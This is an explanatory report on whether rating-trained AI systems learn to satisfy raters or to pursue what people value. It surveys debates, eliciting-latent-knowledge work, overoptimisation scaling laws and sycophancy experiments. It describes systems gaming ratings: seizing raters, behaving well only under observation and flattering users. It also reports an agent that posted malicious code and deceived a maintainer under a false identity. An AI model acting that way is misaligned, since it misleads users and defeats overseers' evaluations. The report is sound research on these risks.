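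Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study imperfectly aligned AI systems in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. Their simplest model has a finite number of possible outcomes, each worth between 0 and 1 to people, and developers can guarantee that an AI system values all but a small fraction of them exactly as people do. They prove that if people regard no outcome as perfect, a single misjudged outcome can be enough for unlimited optimisation to produce the worst outcome.

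Cross and colleagues give the example of a railway junction with four settings, worth 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and, for the one that causes a crash, 0. The system assigns the correct values to the first three settings but a value of 1 to the crash. If all four settings are equally likely at first, their average true value is 0.5. Applying the formula for the ideal policy lowers this to 0.26 at β = 10 and to less than 0.01 at β = 50. They conclude that developers should limit optimisation, for example by having a system choose at random among the options it rates highly instead of always taking the top-rated one.

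Their theorem shows that a disastrous set of values can pass the developers' test, but not that training tends to produce one, so much of Tyre's doubt remains. A reader of the exchange who had worked on the mathematics with Drake Thomas pointed out that strong selection can even help. If the score is the true reward plus an independent error, and extreme errors are rarer than extreme true rewards, selecting for the score keeps raising the true reward. Another reader objected that real errors are not independent of what the system produces. The outcome depends on how errors are distributed across the outputs a policy could produce, including those nobody has rated.

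### Having a concept and pursuing it

Tyre suggested that enough examples might remove the dangerous errors and leave open only questions that don't matter. He imagined giving a powerful learner a trillion examples of happy situations, such as picnics and reading on a rainy day, along with similar situations that went badly. Because people's concept of happiness is vague, the learner would need only to exclude interpretations that would horrify us. Tyre would not mind if it counted happy people who exist as computer simulations, but he would object strongly if it counted unconscious imitations of people having fun.

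Wentworth answered by distinguishing between having a concept of human happiness and aiming at happiness. He expects a network to form the concept and use it to predict and describe the world, even without labelled examples. He does not expect training on ratings to produce a network that makes plans aimed at happiness. Whenever ratings and happiness diverge during training, a system that aims at ratings earns more reward, so training favours that aim. He thinks the result might be all right if developers could make the concept of happiness itself the target.

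Wentworth described several things a powerful system might do if it aimed at high ratings. It might arrange the world to look good in whatever snapshots a rater would see, force the raters to press the approval button, or take over the software and fill the database with approvals. Tyre objected that training would penalise such behaviour heavily. Wentworth replied that a system with an accurate model of its own training would behave well in a simulated test, because real people outside the simulation would mark it down for seizing simulated raters. Outside the test, the same reasoning would favour seizing the real raters. He said this requires no long-term plan to deceive anyone.

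Tyre then said that, for a good outcome, a network penalised for stabbing and shooting people has to generalise far enough to avoid violating anyone's bodily autonomy, or it will find some other way to hurt them. But it must not generalise so far that it learns only to do whatever the raters will approve. He thought the network might learn a simple rule against harming people early, before it could model its raters in detail, and then keep it. Wentworth thought that more capable systems would rely less on such rules and more on explicit models and planning. Tyre was only partly convinced, because GPT-4, the leading language model at the time, seemed fairly general and might still consist mostly of overlapping rules of thumb.

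Much therefore depends on when a network becomes able to model its raters and what goals it already pursues by then. Neither side had measurements of the timing or the goals.

### Why training might land closer to the intended target

The writer Zack Davis challenged Yudkowsky's claim with evidence that neural networks learn well from very noisy labels. Suppose a network trains on images of handwritten digits, and each image appears 10 times with the right label and 200 times with a label drawn at random from the ten digits. The right label then appears about 30 times and each wrong one about 20 times. A network that learns the most common label for each image will be right, even though six-sevenths of the labels are wrong. Experiments with real networks gave similar results, and Davis asked why biased ratings should do more than slightly reduce performance.

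The label-noise argument works only if the right label is the most common one. In the earlier worked example, most raters chose the fluent wrong answer, so a learner that is robust to noise will learn to prefer it. A bias can also do harm without changing the majority, because it still shifts the gap between the answers' scores. The argument is a good reply to concerns about careless raters, but it doesn't answer Yudkowsky's claim, which was about errors that recur.

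Davis had a stronger argument, based on how developers build language models. The models acquire most of their abilities by predicting human text, and the penalty in RLHF keeps them close to that starting point. He expected some flattery, since raters reward it, but not threats or bribes, which would take a model much further from human text. Wentworth replied that threats and bribes are rare because they don't work well on raters. He argued that the errors that work are the ones nobody notices, such as a false belief that the raters share, a citation nobody checks, or advice whose harm appears years later. Training on human text would, if anything, make these errors easier to predict.

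Always using a trick that the starting model uses in one answer out of n adds ln n to the penalized divergence. That is about 6.9 for a trick found in one answer in 1,000, and about 27.6 for a strategy found in one answer in a trillion. The penalty therefore discourages exotic strategies such as bribery, as Davis expected, but does much less to discourage the ordinary human tricks that worry Wentworth.

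Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, rejects the assumption that a trained system will aim at reward. In his account, reward shapes a network much as a chisel shapes stone, and the result need not resemble the reward. A dog trainer may give a treat when the dog lifts its front paws, but only as a step towards teaching it to stand on its hind legs. People, too, often decline what would reward them most. Someone can refuse heroin because they know it would change what they want. On this view, a rating system need not be safe to maximise, because the trained system isn't trying to maximise it. Turner adds that a system that came to care about something good early in training would have a reason to steer its later training so that it kept caring about it.

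Turner and Yudkowsky agree that training on a reward need not produce a system that pursues that reward. They disagree about whether developers can predict and influence what it pursues instead. Even if Turner is right, the milder problem remains, because if raters reward fluent wrong answers, training will make a policy write more of them whether or not it has any goal concerning ratings. Turner himself regards bad reward signals that instil unwanted values as a central difficulty. A reader of the Tyre-Wentworth exchange found Turner's arguments sensible for systems trained like ChatGPT, but not for systems that seek out new information and learn from it on their own.

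A further hope is that human values are a natural concept for a network to learn. Wentworth has argued that different learners studying the same world tend to form the same concepts, because those concepts summarise it efficiently. He calls this idea natural abstraction. If values are among these concepts, ratings only need to pick out something the network has already learned. Yudkowsky expects the opposite, and in *AGI Ruin* he describes the contents of such networks as "utterly alien".

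Wentworth wasn't sure that even happiness is a single concept. What people enjoy at the time, what they remember enjoying and what satisfies them in the long run don't match well. By his estimate, queues took up 95% of his time at a theme park but only about 30% of his memories of it. Tyre thought that the various kinds of happiness overlap enough for a network to find them. He also took hope from social status. Natural selection left people pursuing status even in careers that didn't exist when humans evolved, so he reasoned that a blind optimisation process can direct minds towards an abstract concept that carries over to new conditions. He admitted that he might be calling status the target only because people ended up pursuing it.

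Even if values are a natural concept, "what raters approve of" may be one too, since approval follows regular patterns and human text is full of evidence about it. A network could well form both concepts, and then it matters which one it learns to use to predict the ratings.

### The direct translator and the human simulator

In December 2021, Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center described this choice in their work on eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a network to report the information it contains. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One network predicts what the vault's camera will show, which requires modeling what happens in the vault. Developers add a component to this network, called the reporter, and train it to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?", using cases in which people are confident of the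 answer.

The reporter could learn either of two methods. A direct translator puts into words what the network has worked out about the diamond. A human simulator answers with what a person watching the footage would believe. The two agree whenever people judge correctly. If a thief steals the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, then asked whether the diamond is still there, the direct translator answers no and the human simulator answers yes.

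Training data alone cannot favour the direct translator. Both methods fit perfectly if every label is correct, and the human simulator fits better if raters were fooled in even a few cases. A preference for simple explanations might still help, but as data accumulate, systematic errors in the labels will outweigh any fixed advantage in simplicity. Suppose that raters label 10,000 cases and get 50 wrong, and that a learner chooses the explanation that takes the fewest bits to write down, including any exceptions. Listing the direct translator's 50 mismatches takes about 450 bits, so the learner chooses it only if its program is at least that much shorter than the human simulator's. With a million labels and the same error rate, it would have to be about 45,000 bits shorter.

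It is also unclear whether the direct translator is simpler. If a network's concepts differ greatly from ours, translating them could be very complicated, whereas a simulator could reuse what the network has already learned about people. In 2015 Christiano had suggested that the answer might depend on the kind of simplicity. A search for short programs would tend to find a model of the person who gives the labels, while a search for small circuits would tend to find a model of the thing labelled. In the 2021 work, the researchers considered various ways to make training favour the direct translator, but they could imagine a network that would defeat each one. They were looking for a method that works in the worst case, so their failure to find one doesn't show that real networks usually become human simulators.

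The same two possibilities exist for a preference model. A larger model may detect the mistake that 75% of raters overlook in the worked example. It could then score the wrong answer lower, or predict more accurately that most raters will miss the mistake. Training on the raters' labels rewards the more accurate prediction. Wentworth accepted that raters who knew everything would largely remove the problem during training, but even their labels would not determine whether a system learned to pursue happy people or ratings that indicate happy people, since the two would always coincide. Tyre asked whether it would be enough for raters to know everything that the AI system knows, and Wentworth answered "maybe".

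### Christiano's warning in November 2026

Christiano returned to the subject in a lecture series in Toronto in November 2026, organised with Geoffrey Hinton. He warned of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes him as putting the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports that both researchers consider RLHF a temporary fix, because training rewards a system for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they think AI systems are learning to game the grading.

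Christiano's example was a safety test by the UK AI Security Institute earlier that year. An agent running on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code to complete a task, then used a false identity to persuade the person who maintained the software that the code was reasonable. The incident is clear evidence that a system deceived someone to complete a task, but weaker evidence about preference models, because we can't tell from it whether the system learned this behaviour from flawed ratings, automatic scoring of tasks or something else. Baum (2026) argues in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* that if breaking a safety rule earns more reward on average than obeying it, even after penalties, training can favour treating the rule as an obstacle rather than as evidence of what people intended.

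Other researchers who work on these risks are less sure of the outcome. Rohin Shah, head of AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, told interviewer Robert Wiblin that there is "no particularly compelling argument" that AI systems will end up with catastrophically wrong goals by default, though he finds it plausible enough to work on. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic considered most current models "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about later ones (evhub, 2025, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*). Christiano expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models, but he gives no single current approach better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

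### Where the predictions differ

Both sides expect models trained on ratings to flatter people to some extent, so flattery alone isn't evidence for either side. They disagree more clearly about what happens when networks grow, optimisation strengthens or conditions change.

| Test | If networks mainly learn how people rate | If networks mainly learn what people value |
|---|---|---|
| Train larger preference models on the same flawed labels and check them against better answers | They reproduce the raters' shared errors more faithfully | They correct some errors that most raters made |
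| Optimise a policy harder against the scores | True quality eventually falls while scores rise | True quality keeps rising or levels off |
| Tell a policy that a different kind of rater will judge it | Its answers shift towards that rater's blind spots | Its answers to factual questions stay the same |
| Offer a new way to tamper with the ratings | It tampers if that pays | It refrains, even if training never covered the case |

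A network might correct its raters' errors on simple facts, where it has a clear concept of the truth, but copy their judgments on matters of taste or long-term advice.

Most of these tests need a standard better than the labels used for training. If the people judging the results share the raters' blind spots, a network that has learned to exploit them will look excellent. One solution is to train a network on labels from a deliberately weak supervisor and then check it against answers the researchers know are right.

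Developers can also withhold some of their requirements from training and use them to test the system. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, propose this for tasks that no single score captures. For example, a self-driving car that learns to imitate people may learn to roll through stop signs as they do, and a separate requirement to stop fully would expose the fault. They prove how many fresh requirements developers need to estimate how much worse a system does on requirements it wasn't trained on. With the simplest method, about 3,500 are enough to estimate that gap to within 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, with 95% confidence. They leave open when learning will carry over to unseen requirements, and how to choose requirements that capture what people intend. If the people who write the requirements overlook the same faults as the raters, the test won't reveal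 those faults.

One problem with the tampering test is that a system may recognise it as a test. Christiano said in Toronto that systems already adjust their behaviour to what they believe an evaluator is looking for (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). A system that has learned to satisfy evaluators would then refrain from tampering while observed, just as a system that shares people's values would.

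## Experiments in which the right answer is known

Developers seldom have anything better than raters' judgments to check a preference model against. Researchers can get around this by choosing a task whose answers they know, training a model on labels that contain errors, and testing it against the true answers. Some of these experiments test whether a model learns the right answers despite the errors in its labels. Others measure what happens when researchers heavily optimize a policy for a flawed score.

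### Random errors and errors with a pattern

In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) ran experiments like those Davis relied on. For every correctly labelled image of a handwritten digit, they added as many as 100 images with random labels. At that ratio, about 11 of every 101 labels are right, compared with 10.1 if all the labels were random. Their best network still recognised 91% of new digits. On harder tasks, fewer random labels were enough to reduce accuracy, but networks still did well on photographs with five or ten random labels for each correct one.

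Random errors mainly increase the amount of data needed to reach a given accuracy. With 10 random labels for each reliable one, a network needed about 2,000 reliable labels to reach 90% accuracy in classifying digits. With 50 random labels for each reliable one, it needed about 10,000 reliable labels.

Rolnick and colleagues then concentrated the wrong labels on particular digits, such as the one that networks most often confuse with the right digit. With 20 noisy labels for each reliable one, accuracy changed little until the most common wrong label was almost as frequent as the right label.

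The worked example is already past that point, and its errors are of a different kind. In these experiments, a wrong label could depend only on which digit the image showed. Raters' errors depend on the particular answer, because fluency hides some mistakes better than others. A network can detect fluency and learn the rule behind the errors.

### A weak teacher and a strong student

Small language models make mistakes that depend on the text in front of them, which brings them closer to human raters than a random-number generator is. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used such models as stand-ins for people. They trained a small model, the teacher, on correct labels and had it label new examples. They then trained a much larger model, the student, on the teacher's labels, mistakes included. For comparison they trained the same large model on correct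 labels, which gave a ceiling. Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy).

If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 90% and the student scores 75%, the student has recovered half the gap between the teacher and the ceiling. A student that only copied its teacher would score 60% and recover none of it.

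All the models came from the family of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, and the largest was trained with about ten million times as much computing power as the smallest. Students beat their teachers in almost every setting, but the margin varied widely.

| Task | Gap recovered by ordinary training | Effect of the best remedy |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks, such as judging sentiment or answering science questions | Over 20% even with very weak teachers, and often over 50% for the largest students | From about 25% to nearly 80% for the weakest teacher and largest student |
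| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest teachers, and sometimes over 40% when student and teacher are close in size | Higher when models of intermediate size pass the labels up in steps |
| Predicting raters' choices between ChatGPT answers | About 10%, and almost never over 20% | 10 to 20 points higher after extra training on the text of the answers |

The last row, preference modelling, is the task closest to the question of what a preference model learns, and it has the weakest result. Burns and colleagues leave the reason open. The "correct" labels in that row were the choices of OpenAI's human raters, so a student that recovered the whole gap would have avoided the small model's mistakes but still learned the raters' own.

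The remedy that worked so well on language tasks added a term to the training objective that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the label. It mainly reduced the copying of mistakes. In a few cases the student matched the truth better than it matched its training labels, which is what optimists about generalisation hope for.

In the same experiments, when the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data, because it had begun to learn the teacher's errors. Stopping at the best moment would have added about 5 points to the gap recovered on preference data, but finding that moment requires the true answers. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data, ordinary training on the teacher's labels should make the student imitate the teacher perfectly and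 recover none of the gap, so the student's advantage comes from stopping well short of convergence.

Longer training made students agree with their teachers' mistakes more often, but larger students agreed with them less often than smaller students did, even though they had more capacity to learn the mistakes. Larger models therefore don't always reproduce the flaws in their labels more faithfully. Whether the same is true with human raters depends on how easily a model can imitate them.

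### Errors that are easy to imitate

Burns and colleagues tested this by comparing label sets that had the same accuracy but different kinds of error. In one experiment they built teachers that used only some of the features available to the student, so the student could reproduce any teacher exactly. The student barely improved on the teacher. When they replaced the teacher's mistakes with the same number of random ones, the student was much more accurate than its labels. When they added random errors to a teacher's labels, the student removed them and ended close to the original teacher's accuracy. The rating model from the start of the report predicts this last result.

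Another experiment made it trivial for the model to imitate its teacher. Each question in a set of language tasks came with an added sentence that gave the teacher's answer as someone's opinion and asked what the model thought. With ordinary training, the share of the gap recovered fell from around 20% to 0.2%. With the confidence term, it fell from around 80% to about 5%, though this varied widely between tasks.

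A theorem in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) explains the pattern for regression, where a model predicts a number and the error is the average squared miss:

student's error ≤ teacher's error − disagreement between student and teacher.

If the teacher's error is 0.20 and the student's predictions differ from the teacher's labels by 0.05 on the same measure, the student's error is at most 0.15. The student improves on the teacher because it can represent the truth but not all of the teacher's mistakes. If the student can fit the teacher's labels perfectly, the difference between its predictions and those labels is zero, and no improvement is guaranteed.

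A student model may do less well with human labels than with labels from a small language model, because raters should be much easier to imitate. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human text, including human errors and opinions, but nothing in that training teaches them to imitate a small language model. Burns and colleagues regard this as one of the two main ways in which their set-up may overstate the student's performance.

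The student may also have seen the answers already, since the text it trained on contains plenty of correct human reasoning about such tasks. In a test of this with images, an old classifier with 56.6% accuracy taught two newer networks that had learned from pictures without category labels. The students reached 60.7% and 64.2%, closing 58% and 42% of the gap between the teacher's accuracy and their own ceilings. So prior exposure to answers doesn't explain the whole effect.

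A student's gains may also fail to carry over to new material. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) applies the teacher-student design to preference models and evaluates them under a shift in preferences, as happens when a model trained on one group's choices is used for another's. Even training on correct labels may not help with harder cases. When Burns and colleagues trained models on correctly labelled easy chess puzzles, the models did no better on hard puzzles than before training, and sometimes did slightly worse.

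### Looking for the truth inside the model

A network that gives the answers its raters would give might still compute the right answer internally. In the diamond example, a human simulator may contain the information that a direct translator would report. Researchers look for this information with a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the network's internal activity whether a statement is true.

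On a set of language tasks, Burns and colleagues used correct labels to train probes that read answers from a model's internal activity. The probes reached 72% accuracy on a model with no training on the task, while training the whole model on correct labels gave 82%. When they instead trained the model on a weak teacher's flawed labels, a new probe, again fitted with correct labels, reached 78%. Training on flawed labels had made the correct answers easier for a probe to read, although the model's own answers were less accurate than the probe's. Burns and colleagues relate this to work by Polina Kirichenko and colleagues, who found that networks trained on biased labels can give very biased answers while still representing the intended concept clearly.

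In 2023 Alex Mallen and colleagues trained "quirky" language models to make a consistent kind of mistake when the name Bob appears in the prompt and to answer correctly otherwise. Probes fitted on prompts without Bob usually still recovered the right answer when the model gave the wrong one. The two settings differed in how well true statements could be told from false ones, and the best method closed 89% of that gap, or 75% on questions harder than any used to fit the probe.

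Both results are good evidence that training on wrong answers needn't erase the right ones, but weaker evidence that developers could recover the right answers when they most need them. Burns and colleagues used correct labels to fit their probes. Mallen and colleagues used only easy questions, which is more realistic, but their models also had to answer truthfully whenever Bob was absent, so training encouraged them to keep track of the truth. Training on the choices of raters who all miss the same mistake would not encourage this. These probes also detect facts, and nobody has a set of value judgments, even easy ones, whose labels everyone would accept as correct for fitting a probe.

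### Optimising against an imperfect score

All these experiments measure how accurately a model predicts. RLHF then trains a policy on the predictions, which can turn a small inaccuracy into a large one. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this effect using a large preference model, called the gold model, as the true reward. The researchers labelled whichever of two answers the gold model scored higher as the preferred one, and trained smaller preference models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised policies against a small model's scores while tracking the gold model's scores.

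They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, and the other was best-of-n sampling, where the policy writes n answers and the preference model picks the one with the highest score. In both cases the small model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score's gain follows

best-of-n: d × (u − v × d)

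reinforcement learning: d × (u − v × ln d).

Here u sets how fast the gold score improves at first, and v sets how fast the improvement decays. With best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = u/(2v) and returns to zero at twice that distance. If u were 1 and v were 0.2, for example, the gain would peak at 1.25 when d = 2.5, and by d = 5 the policy would be no better than when it started. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data on up to 1,000 samples, and it still held when they checked it on up to 60,000.

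Larger preference models had a smaller v, so their peaks came later and were higher. For reinforcement learning, u hardly depended on size. Training on more comparisons also helped, though the trend was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, preference models of every size did little better than chance. Going over the same comparisons four times made no difference, but using four times as many comparisons improved results substantially.

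A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, since it was better to begin with, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence from the starting model. The usual penalty for this divergence worked much like stopping training early. It didn't raise the gold score at a given divergence, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings.

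Gao and colleagues prove the earlier point about independent errors for the case where both rewards and errors follow a bell curve. Random error of this kind can't explain the fall in the gold score by itself, and they attribute the fall mainly to outputs unlike any in the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the comparisons, a preference model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

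The same curve appears with direct preference optimisation and similar methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgments in place of the true reward and found that the formula from reinforcement learning fitted the results with half the error of a simple quadratic. Smaller models relied more on length. Correcting for length did not stop the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

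Gao and colleagues had no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The gain in true reward is roughly proportional to

√(the smaller of ln M and K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence that the developer allows. This fits 97% to 99% of the variation in their results. The reasoning behind it is that M comparisons can involve only so many answers, and the best of m random answers beats the average by about √(2 ln m) standard deviations. Picking a good answer therefore gets harder to improve on as m grows.

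The achievable gain grows very slowly with more data. Increasing the number of comparisons, M, from 10,000 to a million raises ln M from 9.2 to 13.8 and that gain by about 22%. A developer should let the policy drift further as data accumulate, but only in step with ln M, because the data can't reliably guide optimisation beyond that point. Aouad and colleagues found that the law also holds when the labels contain random errors that follow the Bradley-Terry model.

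Neither set of experiments introduced systematic errors into the labels. The curves measure the damage caused when a preference model mispredicts the labels, and that damage shrinks as models and datasets grow. Gao and colleagues state that their set-up omits a second source of over-optimisation, the gap between the labels and what people intend.

### What a simulated rater leaves out

The gold model in the 2022 experiments was a preference model from the InstructGPT work, trained on the choices of human contractors. If those contractors tended to miss errors in fluent prose, the gold model probably learned to miss them too. A policy that got better at writing fluent errors would then appear to improve by the "true" standard.

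The smaller preference models were also built like the gold model, so both may go wrong on the same outputs. Gao and colleagues list this as a reason their results might not transfer. Errors shared with the gold model wouldn't be counted, so the small models would look more accurate than they are.

A simulated rater also has settled preferences by design, while people often don't. People's inconsistency makes them harder to learn from than a gold model, but they can notice mistakes and complain, which gives developers a source of correction that a fixed program doesn't provide.

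People can also be misled in ways that a fixed scoring program can't. A capable policy might persuade a rater of something false or conceal what it has done. In 2022, Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this, and warned that the curves might no longer hold once systems could.

The experimenter decides how often a simulated rater errs, which is perhaps the most basic limit of these experiments. They can show what follows if three-quarters of raters miss a mistake, but measuring how many actually miss it requires studying people. As a partial remedy, Burns and colleagues suggest having schoolchildren supervise today's strongest models and checking whether the results resemble those obtained with weak models as supervisors.

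### How a small bias grows

Shapira and colleagues came closer to real raters by studying public preference models trained on human comparisons. They looked at sycophancy, here meaning agreement with a user's false belief. Their questions were mostly factual, so they could check the answers.

Their first theorem covers any behaviour that an answer either shows or doesn't show. If the behaviour has probability p under the starting model, the ideal policy at optimisation strength β changes that probability by

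p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z.

Here m₁ is the average of e^(β × score) over answers that show the behaviour, m₀ is the same average over answers that don't, and Z is the average over all answers. A behaviour becomes more common exactly when it is positively correlated with e^(β × score) among the starting model's answers. When β is small, this means that answers with the behaviour have a higher average score than answers without it. Because of the factor p × (1 − p), training barely changes how common a behaviour is if the starting model almost never or almost always shows it.

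The worked example shows how much a slight lead in fitted score can matter. The fluent wrong answer scores 0.10 higher than the correct one, but its true reward is 2.94 lower. Suppose the starting model gives the wrong answer 30% of the time and the correct answer otherwise.

| Optimisation strength (β) | Probability of the wrong answer | Average fitted score | Average true reward | Divergence from the start |
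|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0.03 | −0.88 | 0 |
| 10 | 54% | 0.05 | −1.58 | 0.12 |
| 50 | 98% | 0.10 | −2.89 | 1.11 |

Training raises the average fitted score by 0.07 and lowers the average true reward by about 2, with the correct answer counted as 0 in both averages. The true reward falls from the start, rather than rising first as in Gao and colleagues' curves, because the labels themselves favour the wrong answer. On a realistic mixture of requests, improvements where raters judge well could hide such a fall. The divergence is also small, so penalising it would do little to prevent the fall.

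The outcome is very sensitive to how many raters notice the mistake. If 30% notice it instead of 25%, the correct answer leads by 0.04, and the same training at β = 50 brings the wrong answer down to about 5%.

With more than two answers, the direction can change as β grows. Suppose that agreeing answers all score 1, while 99% of correcting answers score 0 and the remaining 1% score 5. If the starting model agrees half the time, it will agree about 60% of the time at β = 0.5 but only 3% at β = 2, because strong optimisation favours the rare corrections that score 5. In other cases, the rare high-scoring answers could just as well be flattering ones.

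Shapira and colleagues trace the score gap to raters by measuring their bias. For each pair of an agreeing and a correcting answer, they compute the log-odds that raters choose the agreeing one, and then average over all pairs. If the Bradley-Terry model fits the choices, this average equals the gap in average score, so a positive average means that sycophancy grows under weak optimisation. When the model fits imperfectly, that conclusion is safe only if the bias exceeds an allowance for the misfit.

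Weak optimisation can reduce agreement even when raters choose the agreeing answer in most comparisons. Suppose they choose it 60% of the time in 90% of pairs, and 1% of the time in the other 10%, where it is absurd. They choose it in 54% of all comparisons, but the average log-odds of choosing it is about −0.1, so weak optimisation would make agreement less common.

The researchers tested how often real preference models favour agreement by adding a user's opinion to factual questions. In some prompts the user suggested an answer, and in others the user challenged the answer the model had just given. For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with three preference models ranging from 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. The agreeing answers had the higher average score for 30% to 40% of prompts, and the largest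 preference model did no better than the smallest.

They then tested whether the scores' tilt towards agreement predicts the effect of optimising for them. A different language model wrote n answers to each of the same prompts, and a preference model picked the best one. As n grew, the chosen answers agreed with the user more often on prompts where the scores had favoured agreement, and less often on the rest. That language model also agreed with users more often after reinforcement learning than before it.

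The prediction held up well, but the 30% to 40% is harder to interpret. The agreeing answers came from a model told to support the user, so they may also have been warmer or more confident, and the researchers did not control for tone or length. Agreeing was also not always a mistake, since in one prompt template the user suggests the correct answer, and one sample question asks for a favourite colour. The researchers put the bias in the prompts and did not change the training labels, so the claim that biased raters lead to biased scores rests on the theorem. They conjecture that scores will favour agreement more when the people who write the prompts also rate the answers, since those raters may share the misconception, but this hasn't been tested.

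### Correcting an error whose direction is known

Shapira and colleagues also derive a correction. Among all policies that agree with false beliefs no more often than the starting model did, they find the one closest to what ordinary RLHF would produce. Developers can obtain it by subtracting a penalty from the score of every agreeing answer:

penalty = (1/β) × ln(m₁/m₀), or zero if that is negative.

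In the worked example, the penalty on the wrong answer is 0.10 at every β, which cancels the lead and keeps the answer at 30%. Matching the score to the true reward would take a penalty of 3.04, the full systematic error, which no one can determine from the ratings. The method also needs a program that detects agreement and a way to know that the user is wrong. Shapira and colleagues haven't tested it in a full training run, but they cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the score reduced sycophancy under best-of-n sampling.

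*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* planted errors in the labels. The researchers took questions that tempt people into known fallacies, such as thinking a specific description more probable than a general one, and paired the right answer with the tempting one. By default, they made three in four labels favour the tempting answer. Models trained on these labels in the usual way learned to prefer it. The researchers then had a language model estimate how likely each choice was to reflect a bias, and lowered the rationality parameter for suspect choices so that they counted for less. Models trained this way chose the right answer more often, without getting worse at unrelated tasks.

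Separate values for the parameter can put the right answer ahead, which a single lower value cannot do. With three wrong labels for every right one, the fitted score favours the right answer only if the parameter for right choices is more than three times the parameter for wrong ones. The language model must therefore tell good choices from bad ones, and it sometimes got them backwards. The researchers used 20 examples with known answers for each type of bias to find and reverse these cases, and also used known answers to decide how sharply to discount suspect labels. So the method needs a small number of trustworthy labels instead of a large number, and it would be hard to apply where people disagree about which choice is the mistake.

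*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses a small set of trusted human labels to correct training on a large set of comparisons labelled by an AI judge. The judge also labels the pairs that people labelled, so the researchers can calculate how much the training loss changes when the judge's labels replace the human ones. They subtract this difference from the loss on the large dataset, after adjusting for differences between the two sets of answers. For instance, if the judge chooses the longer answer 15 percentage points more often than people do, the correction removes that excess on average. In tests on summaries, dialogue and the sentiment of texts, the results came close to those of training with trusted labels throughout.

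The correction moves the judge towards people's choices, so it helps only where those choices are right. In the worked example, an AI judge that spotted the mistake would disagree with most raters, so Xia and colleagues' method would treat the judge's accuracy as a bias to remove.

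## Evidence from human raters and released products

Some researchers have measured how often people miss mistakes or reward flattery, sometimes using tasks with known answers. Others have examined the scores that finished preference models assign. Companies also sometimes publish what they learned when a product trained on ratings went wrong.

### Whether raters reward agreement

Much of this research concerns sycophancy, which here includes both flattery and agreement with false beliefs. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) analyzed 15,000 pairs of answers from a dataset in which Anthropic's raters had picked the more helpful answer in each pair. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness. A simple statistical model given only these comparisons predicted 71.3% of the raters' choices,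 about as many as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data.

Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors of which answer raters chose, though not always the strongest. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful answers, and the two preferences conflict only when the user is wrong.

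Sharma and colleagues therefore tested cases where the user is wrong. They collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. For each they prepared a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a sycophantic answer that argued for the misconception. The preference model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 scored the sycophantic answer above the bare correction 95% of the time, but the bare correction was at a disadvantage because it gave no reasons. The sycophantic answer usually scored below the explained correction, though on the hardest misconceptions it still scored higher 45% of the time.

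Human raters showed the same pattern, usually preferring the explained correction but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They could not look anything up, and the sycophantic answers they saw were unusually persuasive because the researchers had used a preference model to pick each one from 4,096 attempts. But the raters did not hold the misconceptions themselves, which should have made it easier to judge fairly.

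Optimising for the Claude 2 preference model had mixed effects on sycophancy. When the preference model picked the best of up to 32 ordinary answers, two of the three kinds of sycophancy measured became less common. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, two kinds increased, including the tendency to give more favourable feedback on arguments the user liked. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before that stage, so ratings cannot be the only cause.

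In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) rechecked the role of ratings. They argue that because agreeing with the user is often right, studies should test whether raters reward agreement when the user is mistaken. They used a language model to grade how far each answer in three public datasets agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The grader matched the majority of human judges on 92% of 299 test items.

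| | Anthropic's dataset | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose | Paid raters playing the user | Visitors judging answers to their own prompts | Raters in five countries |
| Chosen answer agreed more with the user | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Chosen answer agreed less | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
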